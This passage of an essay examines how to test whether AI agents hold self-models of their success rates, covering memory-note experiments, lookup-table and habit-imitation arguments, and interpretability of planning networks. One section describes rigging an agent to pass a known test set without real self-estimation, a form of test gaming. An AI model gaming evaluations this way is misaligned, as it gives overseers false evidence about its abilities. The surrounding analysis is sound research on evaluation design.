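Accuracy helps show whether a model declines questions selectively or indiscriminately. GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%, and Artificial Analysis found that Astra improved on this without losing accuracy. If Astra had just declined more questions at random, it would have lost many right answers. But Astra may also be able to answer more questions correctly than its predecessor, which could hide some of that loss.

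Hampton's method with monkeys would give a clearer answer. An experimenter could make Gemini 4 Argon answer the questions it had declined. If it did much worse on these than on the ones it had originally answered, its refusals would depend on something related to its knowledge. That could still be a cue anyone could observe, such as how obscure the subject is. The experimenter could also announce that wrong answers will no longer be penalized. A model that estimates its chance of being right should then attempt every question, while one with a fixed habit would keep declining.

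### Notes about past failures

Written notes are the easiest of the four routes to study because anyone can read and edit them. Lewis describes OpenClaw, a widely used harness that keeps an agent's identity, personality and memory in separate text files, which the agent loads each time it starts running and can rewrite. Lewis calls a system "autoreflective" if it can describe its own design and limits, draw conclusions about its own state and incorporate the results, and looks for these abilities in posts that agents wrote for one another on a social network. Such posts can show that an agent describes its limits, but not that the description changes which tasks it attempts.

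Commercial coding agents have also begun to keep notes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, models working on long tasks used to summarise their progress whenever they ran out of room in the prompt, and each summary could lose the reason a fix had failed. Astra can instead keep notes that it doesn't have to compress repeatedly, and it can search the earlier text for details that the notes omit.

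The best evidence on whether agents use the content of their notes comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They tested agents that learn from experience without changing their parameters. The agents' memories were either full records of earlier successful attempts or short lessons that a model had drawn from successes and failures. The researchers altered one type at a time and measured how often the agents then completed their tasks.

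Removing the full records, or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks, usually made the agents much less successful. But altering the lessons made little difference, even when the researchers scrambled key details, substituted irrelevant advice or replaced the whole text with meaningless symbols.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the agents ignored the lessons because they also had the full records. They used a system that stores only lessons, with Gemini 2.5 Flash carrying out tasks on websites. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of tasks, but corrupting them or replacing them with symbols again had almost no effect. The presence of a block of text seems to have helped more than its content did. Tests with the stronger Gemini 3 Pro gave similar results.

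Some lessons were too vague to be useful, and the model could already do some tasks without help. Notes could also be harmful. The researchers examined tasks that an agent had solved without notes but failed with them, and found that the notes had often led it away from the user's request. With Qwen3-32B, this explained 79% of such failures on shopping tasks.

These results suggest that an agent may write sensible lessons without learning from them. But Zhao and colleagues measured success, and a note might change how an agent works without changing how often it succeeds. The lessons were also mainly about how to do tasks. A note about the agent's own weaknesses is most useful for deciding which tasks to attempt, and these agents could not choose their tasks.

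Another reason to doubt such notes is that the agent may be wrong about why it failed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared models' explanations of an error with the same models' accuracy and confidence in other sessions, and found that the explanations could fail to match either. An agent that saves a mistaken explanation may carry it into every later session.

### Swapping the notes

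An experimenter could test whether an agent uses its notes as a self-model by giving it false ones. Suppose one agent succeeds at 40% of database migrations and 80% of spreadsheet tasks, and another, built on a different model, has the opposite strengths. Each attempts 20 tasks of each type, learns the results and records them in its memory file. The experimenter removes any advice on how to do the tasks, because it could change an agent's skill, and leaves only statements such as "I completed 8 of 20 migrations".

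The first agent then receives new tasks under the same payoffs: 10 points for a success, a loss of 10 for a failure and 2 for asking for help. It starts each task in a fresh session and gets no results, so it can't learn from feedback during the test. The tasks must be too long for the model to solve while it is deciding. In some sessions, the agent's file contains its own notes. In others, the file contains those notes with the two success rates swapped, or the other agent's notes presented as its own. The other agent's notes are a useful control because they are as detailed and natural as the originals but wrong about this agent.

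With equal numbers of migrations and spreadsheet tasks, an agent that relied completely on its notes would get these results:

| Memory file | Migrations | Spreadsheets | Average points per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | Ask for help | Attempt | 4 |
| Exchanged rates, or the other agent's notes | Attempt | Ask for help | 0 |
| No notes, attempting everything | Attempt | Attempt | 2 |

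If the agent made the same choices whatever its notes contained, the notes would not be guiding those choices, however accurate they were. If any mention of failure made the agent ask for help more often with both types of task, the notes would be acting as a general warning. There would be good evidence that the agent was using the notes as estimates of its success on each type of task only if its choices reversed when the notes were reversed.

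The agent might also disregard the false notes and keep choosing according to its real abilities. It would then have another source of information about those abilities, perhaps its parameters or the tasks themselves. Testing it with an empty file would show how well it chooses without notes.

The experimenter should also make the agent attempt some tasks of each type under every condition. If false notes changed the agent's choices but left its success rates at 40% and 80%, the experimenter could change the notes without changing the skill. If the notes also made the agent worse at spreadsheets, perhaps by distracting it, a change in its choices would be harder to interpret.

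A further condition would show the agent the other agent's notes, correctly labeled as being about another agent. If the agent treated them exactly like its own, it would be responding to the statement that migrations go well, regardless of which agent the statement was about. We should still expect these notes to have some effect, because models tend to fail at similar tasks, so another model's record is useful evidence. But notes about the agent itself should affect its choices more.

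An agent might also read "I completed 8 of 20 migrations" as an instruction to avoid migrations. To check this, the experimenter could restore the accurate notes and announce that failed migrations will no longer lose points. Attempting a migration would then earn 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average, compared with 2 for asking for help. An agent that uses the note to estimate its chance of success should start attempting migrations at once, while one that treats it as an instruction will keep asking for help.

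If an agent passed all these checks, part of its self-model would be in a text file. The agent would have no privileged access to that part, since anyone who opened the file could make the same forecasts. The file could also go out of date. OpenClaw works with any language model, so an operator can replace the model and keep the old memory, which is an accidental version of this experiment. The new model may be good at migrations, but its notes will still describe the old model's failures.

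## Could a reactive system pass all the tests?

A developer who knew which notes, tasks and payoffs an experimenter planned to use could store the right choice for every case in the agent. The agent would then pass without estimating its own chance of success. This trick works against any finite set of tests that look only at behaviour, so behaviour alone can't prove that a system has a self-model. But tests can make the trick very hard to carry out, and an experimenter who can look inside the system has further evidence.

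### A table of every response

The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so a large team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply.

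Block extends the argument to all behaviour. Programmers could round the signals from a robot's senses finely enough to leave its behaviour unchanged. Only finitely many sequences of rounded signals could occur in a given time, so the programmers could list a response to each.

A table could replace Agent C in the same way. Suppose that on each trial the agent meets one of 10 task labels and one of 10 sets of payoffs, and then gets one of two results. Each trial can go in 200 ways, so ten trials have 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, possible histories. Someone who knew what Agent C would do could write its choice next to each history. The table would pass the test of counterfactual use because it has entries for a new penalty, and the test of transfer because it has entries for unfamiliar tasks. If it also listed Agent C's forecasts, it could predict itself better than an observer who had the agent's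 records but not the table.

The table would fail the test of separability because no single part of it holds a success rate. To make it act as if it succeeded at only half of its database tasks, an experimenter would have to rewrite every entry about those tasks. The designer could add a dial marked "success rate" and list different responses for each setting. But the dial would then guide choices, forecasts and warnings under many payoffs, so it could reasonably be called a small self-model.

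Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* argues that what a system believes depends only on how its outputs depend on its inputs. Pelczar describes a body controlled by a computer that looks up each pattern of sensory signals in a spreadsheet, sends the listed signals to the muscles and opens the next spreadsheet. On this view, that system could have the same beliefs as one with a brain, presumably including beliefs about itself. A self-model, as defined here, is a structure inside the system, so if Pelczar is right, a system might know its limits without having a self-model.

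### Habits that look like planning

A reactive system doesn't need an enormous table to pass the two-step task. Like devaluation, this task is meant to separate model-free from model-based choice, but it does so over many trials. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* how model-free learners can imitate planning on it.

In their simplified version, a subject chooses between two actions, say pressing a left or a right button. The left button leads to a red room 80% of the time and to a blue room otherwise, and the right button does the reverse. One room gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rooms swap these chances every 50 trials.

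Suppose the subject presses left, lands unexpectedly in the blue room and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner raises the value of the left button, so it becomes more likely to press left again. A model-based learner raises the value of the blue room and works out that the right button is the better way to get there, so it becomes more likely to switch.

Akam and colleagues simulated a learner that switches without working anything out. It treats the previous result as a cue, and uses ordinary model-free learning to store a value for each button after each kind of result. With enough practice, it acquires four habits:

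| Previous result | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in the red room | Left |
| No reward in the red room | Right |
| Reward in the blue room | Right |
| No reward in the blue room | Left |

After the unexpected reward in the blue room, this learner presses right, as a planner would, but it stores nothing about where the buttons lead. Its habits also don't need to change when the rooms swap. We can calculate from the probabilities above that this learner wins a reward on about 60% of trials. In the simulations, the simple model-free learner won on 59.4% and the model-based learner on 64.9%.

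Researchers can detect this imitation because the imitator's choice depends only on the previous trial, whereas a model-based learner's choices depend on several. A more sophisticated imitator estimates which room is currently better. If it starts at 50%, one reward in the red room raises the probability that red is better to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%, ignoring the small chance that the rooms have just swapped. It then usually presses the button that goes with the room more likely to be better. This imitator won about as often as the model-based learner, and its choices followed a very similar pattern. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting mathematical models to ten sessions of 10,000 trials each, but people usually do only about 200 trials.

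The standard analysis can mislead researchers even about the simplest learner. It compares how often a subject repeats a choice after each combination of result (reward or none) and transition (to the room the button usually leads to, or to the other one). A learner that already strongly prefers the better button will more often land in the expected room and get a reward, and will then repeat its choice because of that existing preference. On the simplified task, this made the simple model-free learner look partly model-based until Akam and colleagues adjusted for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

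An agent could imitate a self-model in much the same way. Suppose Agent A stores a separate value for each combination of task label, announced penalty and available tools. If its training included database tasks with penalties of 10 and 30 points, it has learned values of 4 and −2 for attempting them. When the operator announces the higher penalty, it asks for help at once. If it has also practised without the migration tool, it responds at once when the operator removes that tool. It then matches Agent C on both changes, but has no representation of its success rate.

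### Networks that learn how to learn

Training can produce such behaviour without anyone designing it. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on series of related tasks, using model-free reinforcement learning. Each network received its previous action and reward as inputs. After training, they froze the networks' parameters, so the networks could adapt to a new task only through changes in their internal state. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, because a slow learning method produces a network that can learn quickly by itself.

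On a version of the two-step task, the network's choices had the pattern of a model-based learner. *Been There, Done That* (2018) describes this as the network learning model-based control, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the network was imitating such control in the way Akam and colleagues had described. Their suspicion is reasonable. The links between the actions and the second-stage states stayed the same throughout training, so fixed habits like the four above would have been enough to produce the pattern.

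In another experiment, the network chose among 11 levers over five turns. One of the first ten levers paid 5 points and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid a tenth of the best lever's number, so a payment of 0.2 meant that lever 2 was best. The network learned to pull the eleventh lever once and then the best one. It gave up points to gain information, as an agent that knew it was uncertain might do. But the eleventh lever worked the same way in every round of training, so a short list of rules could produce the same behaviour, and even well-timed exploration may be a trained habit.

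*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) used a two-step task in which the links between actions and states could also change. The agent showed both model-based and model-free patterns. But one of its inputs indicated which links applied, so eight habits, four for each set of links, could in principle have produced the model-based pattern.

*CogBench* (2024) used the task to test language models and score how model-based their choices were. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) claims that solving the task requires an internal representation of how actions lead to states. The simulated imitators are counterexamples to that claim, so a high score is weak evidence that a language model plans.

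### Denying the imitator its practice

The four habits work only because a reward in the red room has reliably meant that the left button is better. A learner has to experience several swaps to discover this, so the risk of imitation is low for people who are told the rules in advance and do 200 trials, but high for animals that train for weeks.

Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues removed this regularity in a task for mice (*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, 2021). A mouse chose a top or bottom port, each of which usually led to a particular side port where it might get water. The researchers occasionally reversed these links, so the place where a mouse had found water no longer had a fixed relation to the best first choice. The 17 mice still adapted, and they behaved very differently when the links were fixed. A mixture of model-based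 and model-free control best explained their choices.

The mouse study also found that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the front of the brain, predicted which state an action would lead to. The researchers controlled nerve cells with light and found that the mice needed this area to update their model-based strategy but not to repeat rewarded actions. This supports the behavioural result, because habits that link a reward's location to an action don't require predicting the next state.

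Reversing the links makes imitation harder but not impossible, because a more complicated imitator could track every combination of links and rewards. The number of combinations it must learn grows quickly as experimenters add conditions. Suppose an agent has ten tools, any of which may be missing, and meets 50 task labels and 20 possible penalties. There are 1,024 possible sets of available tools, so Agent A would need 1,024 × 50 × 20 values, or just over a million, and would have to practise each combination. Agent C could work out its answers from estimates for its skills and tools and a list of which tasks need which tools.

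Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, similarly notes that a table of every possible conversation up to a given length is finite, but grows exponentially with that length and would soon be too large for the observable universe. Some defenders of AI therefore argue that a compact program that could hold any such conversation would have to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason. Aaronson finds the argument interesting but takes no position on whether a program's size can determine if it has a mind.

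Size alone can't show whether a system has a self-model, either. The original Agent A is tiny and has none. If a compact system responds correctly to far more combinations than it could have stored, it must be calculating its responses, but it could be using a general rule about which tasks are hard rather than a model of itself.

### Finding a model that reward created

A network trained by reward can still develop a real model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

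Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, from the network's internal state, which way it would later push a box off each square. The probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move. The researchers then altered the network's internal routes in puzzles that had a short and a long solution. When they changed the player's route, the network took the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size had this effect in 28% to 34% of attempts. Changing a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, which was still more often than random changes.

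*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines how a similar network builds its routes. Some of the network's parameters encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a model of the game. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, but when the researchers strengthened these parameters by a factor of 1.4, it solved a puzzle on a 40 by 40 board. A list of memorised responses would have no comparable part to strengthen.

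These networks represent their own future moves, so in a narrow sense they model their likely behaviour. But the route they represent is mainly a plan, and changing it changes what the network does. Neither study found a representation of how often the network's plans fail. To test for one, researchers would have to find an internal estimate of success and change it without altering the route.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that research on language models will need internal evidence as well as behavioural evidence, as research on animal metacognition did.

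### Where the system ends

Two experimenters can also reach opposite verdicts by testing different systems. After Wang and colleagues froze their network's parameters, the parameters alone no longer adapted, but the network as a whole still adapted through its internal state. If we include the training program, the system could also change its parameters.

Koch argues that anyone who claims a system modifies itself must specify which system they mean. Counting the training program as part of the system makes the system larger but gives the network no new ability. Koch also distinguishes between a network adapting and changing how it adapts. A network that follows the same learned procedure throughout a task changes its behaviour but not its learning method.

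An agent with memory files raises the same problem. A language model alone may have no information about its record on database migrations. An agent that combines the model with its notes can read that it completed 8 of 20 migrations and respond at once to a new penalty. The agent may therefore pass the test of counterfactual use even though the model alone fails it.

Whether the notes count as part of the agent matters even more for self-prediction. If they do, an observer who can't read them may predict the agent less accurately than it predicts itself. If they are an input, the observer must also receive them for the comparison to be fair, and the agent may lose its advantage. An experimenter should therefore decide how to classify the notes before running the test.

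The builders of a system can also have a model that the system lacks. Block compares the conversation machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because a person at the other end hears the questions. The machine's programmers finish their work before the conversation begins, so they never hear the questions. Likewise, people may use a model to fill in Agent C's table, but the table doesn't contain that model.

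### A difference in kind or a matter of degree

The best argument for a sharp difference is that some information can't be recovered from a learned value. If success earns 10 points, Agent A's original value of 4 points could come from succeeding 70% of the time when failure costs 10, or 80% of the time when failure costs 20. The right response to a new penalty depends on which is true, and Agent A can't tell which from the value alone. More practice under the same payoffs would only make the value more accurate. Agent B can distinguish the two cases by its success rate. Akam and colleagues draw a similar line between strategies that predict the next state from the chosen action and strategies that don't.

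The best argument for a matter of degree is that small improvements to a reactive system can gradually produce the missing information. Suppose Agent A has learned values of 4 and −2 for penalties of 10 and 30, and fits a straight line through them:

value = 7 − 0.3 × penalty

For a new penalty of 16 points, the line gives a value of 2.2, so the agent attempts the task. For a penalty of 18, it gives 1.6, so the agent asks for help. Both choices are correct for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. The 0.3 in the formula is the agent's failure rate, although the agent learned only from rewards and nobody designed it to store a failure rate. If the agent also began using that number to warn customers, it would be hard to deny that it had a self-model.

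Akam and colleagues defend the distinction but accept that there are intermediate cases. They suggest that model-free and model-based learning are better seen as a spectrum, and note that their more sophisticated imitator has a kind of world model. Wang and colleagues likewise expect meta-reinforcement learning to produce methods in a "grey area" between the two.

The two views are compatible if we ask about one change at a time. A system either has the information it needs to respond to a given change before receiving feedback or it doesn't, but systems differ in how many changes they can handle this way. Agent B can handle new payoffs but not the loss of a tool, while Agent C can handle both. This comparison also doesn't rely on a model assigned by an observer. Virgo and colleagues showed that an observer can assign such a model to any good regulator.

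### Cheap passes and their controls

Each of the four tests rules out a simpler explanation, but a system without a self-model can still pass it easily. The controls below make this harder, unless the system's training or its designer has already prepared it for them.

| Test | What a pass excludes | Cheapest way to pass without a self-model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual use | Learning from feedback under the new conditions | Store a value for each condition met in training | Use new combinations of conditions that call for different choices from similar familiar ones |
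| Self-prediction | Relying only on records that an observer also has | Produce the answer early and read off the prediction | Ask about success rates across many tasks, and train an observer on the same records |
| Transfer | Learning from rewards in the new situation | Use a general sign of difficulty, such as the length of a task | Change the system's ability while keeping the tasks the same |
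| Separability | The estimate and the skill being a single process | Store an action value that an experimenter can overwrite | Overwrite the number, change the payoffs and check whether the choices fit a false success rate |
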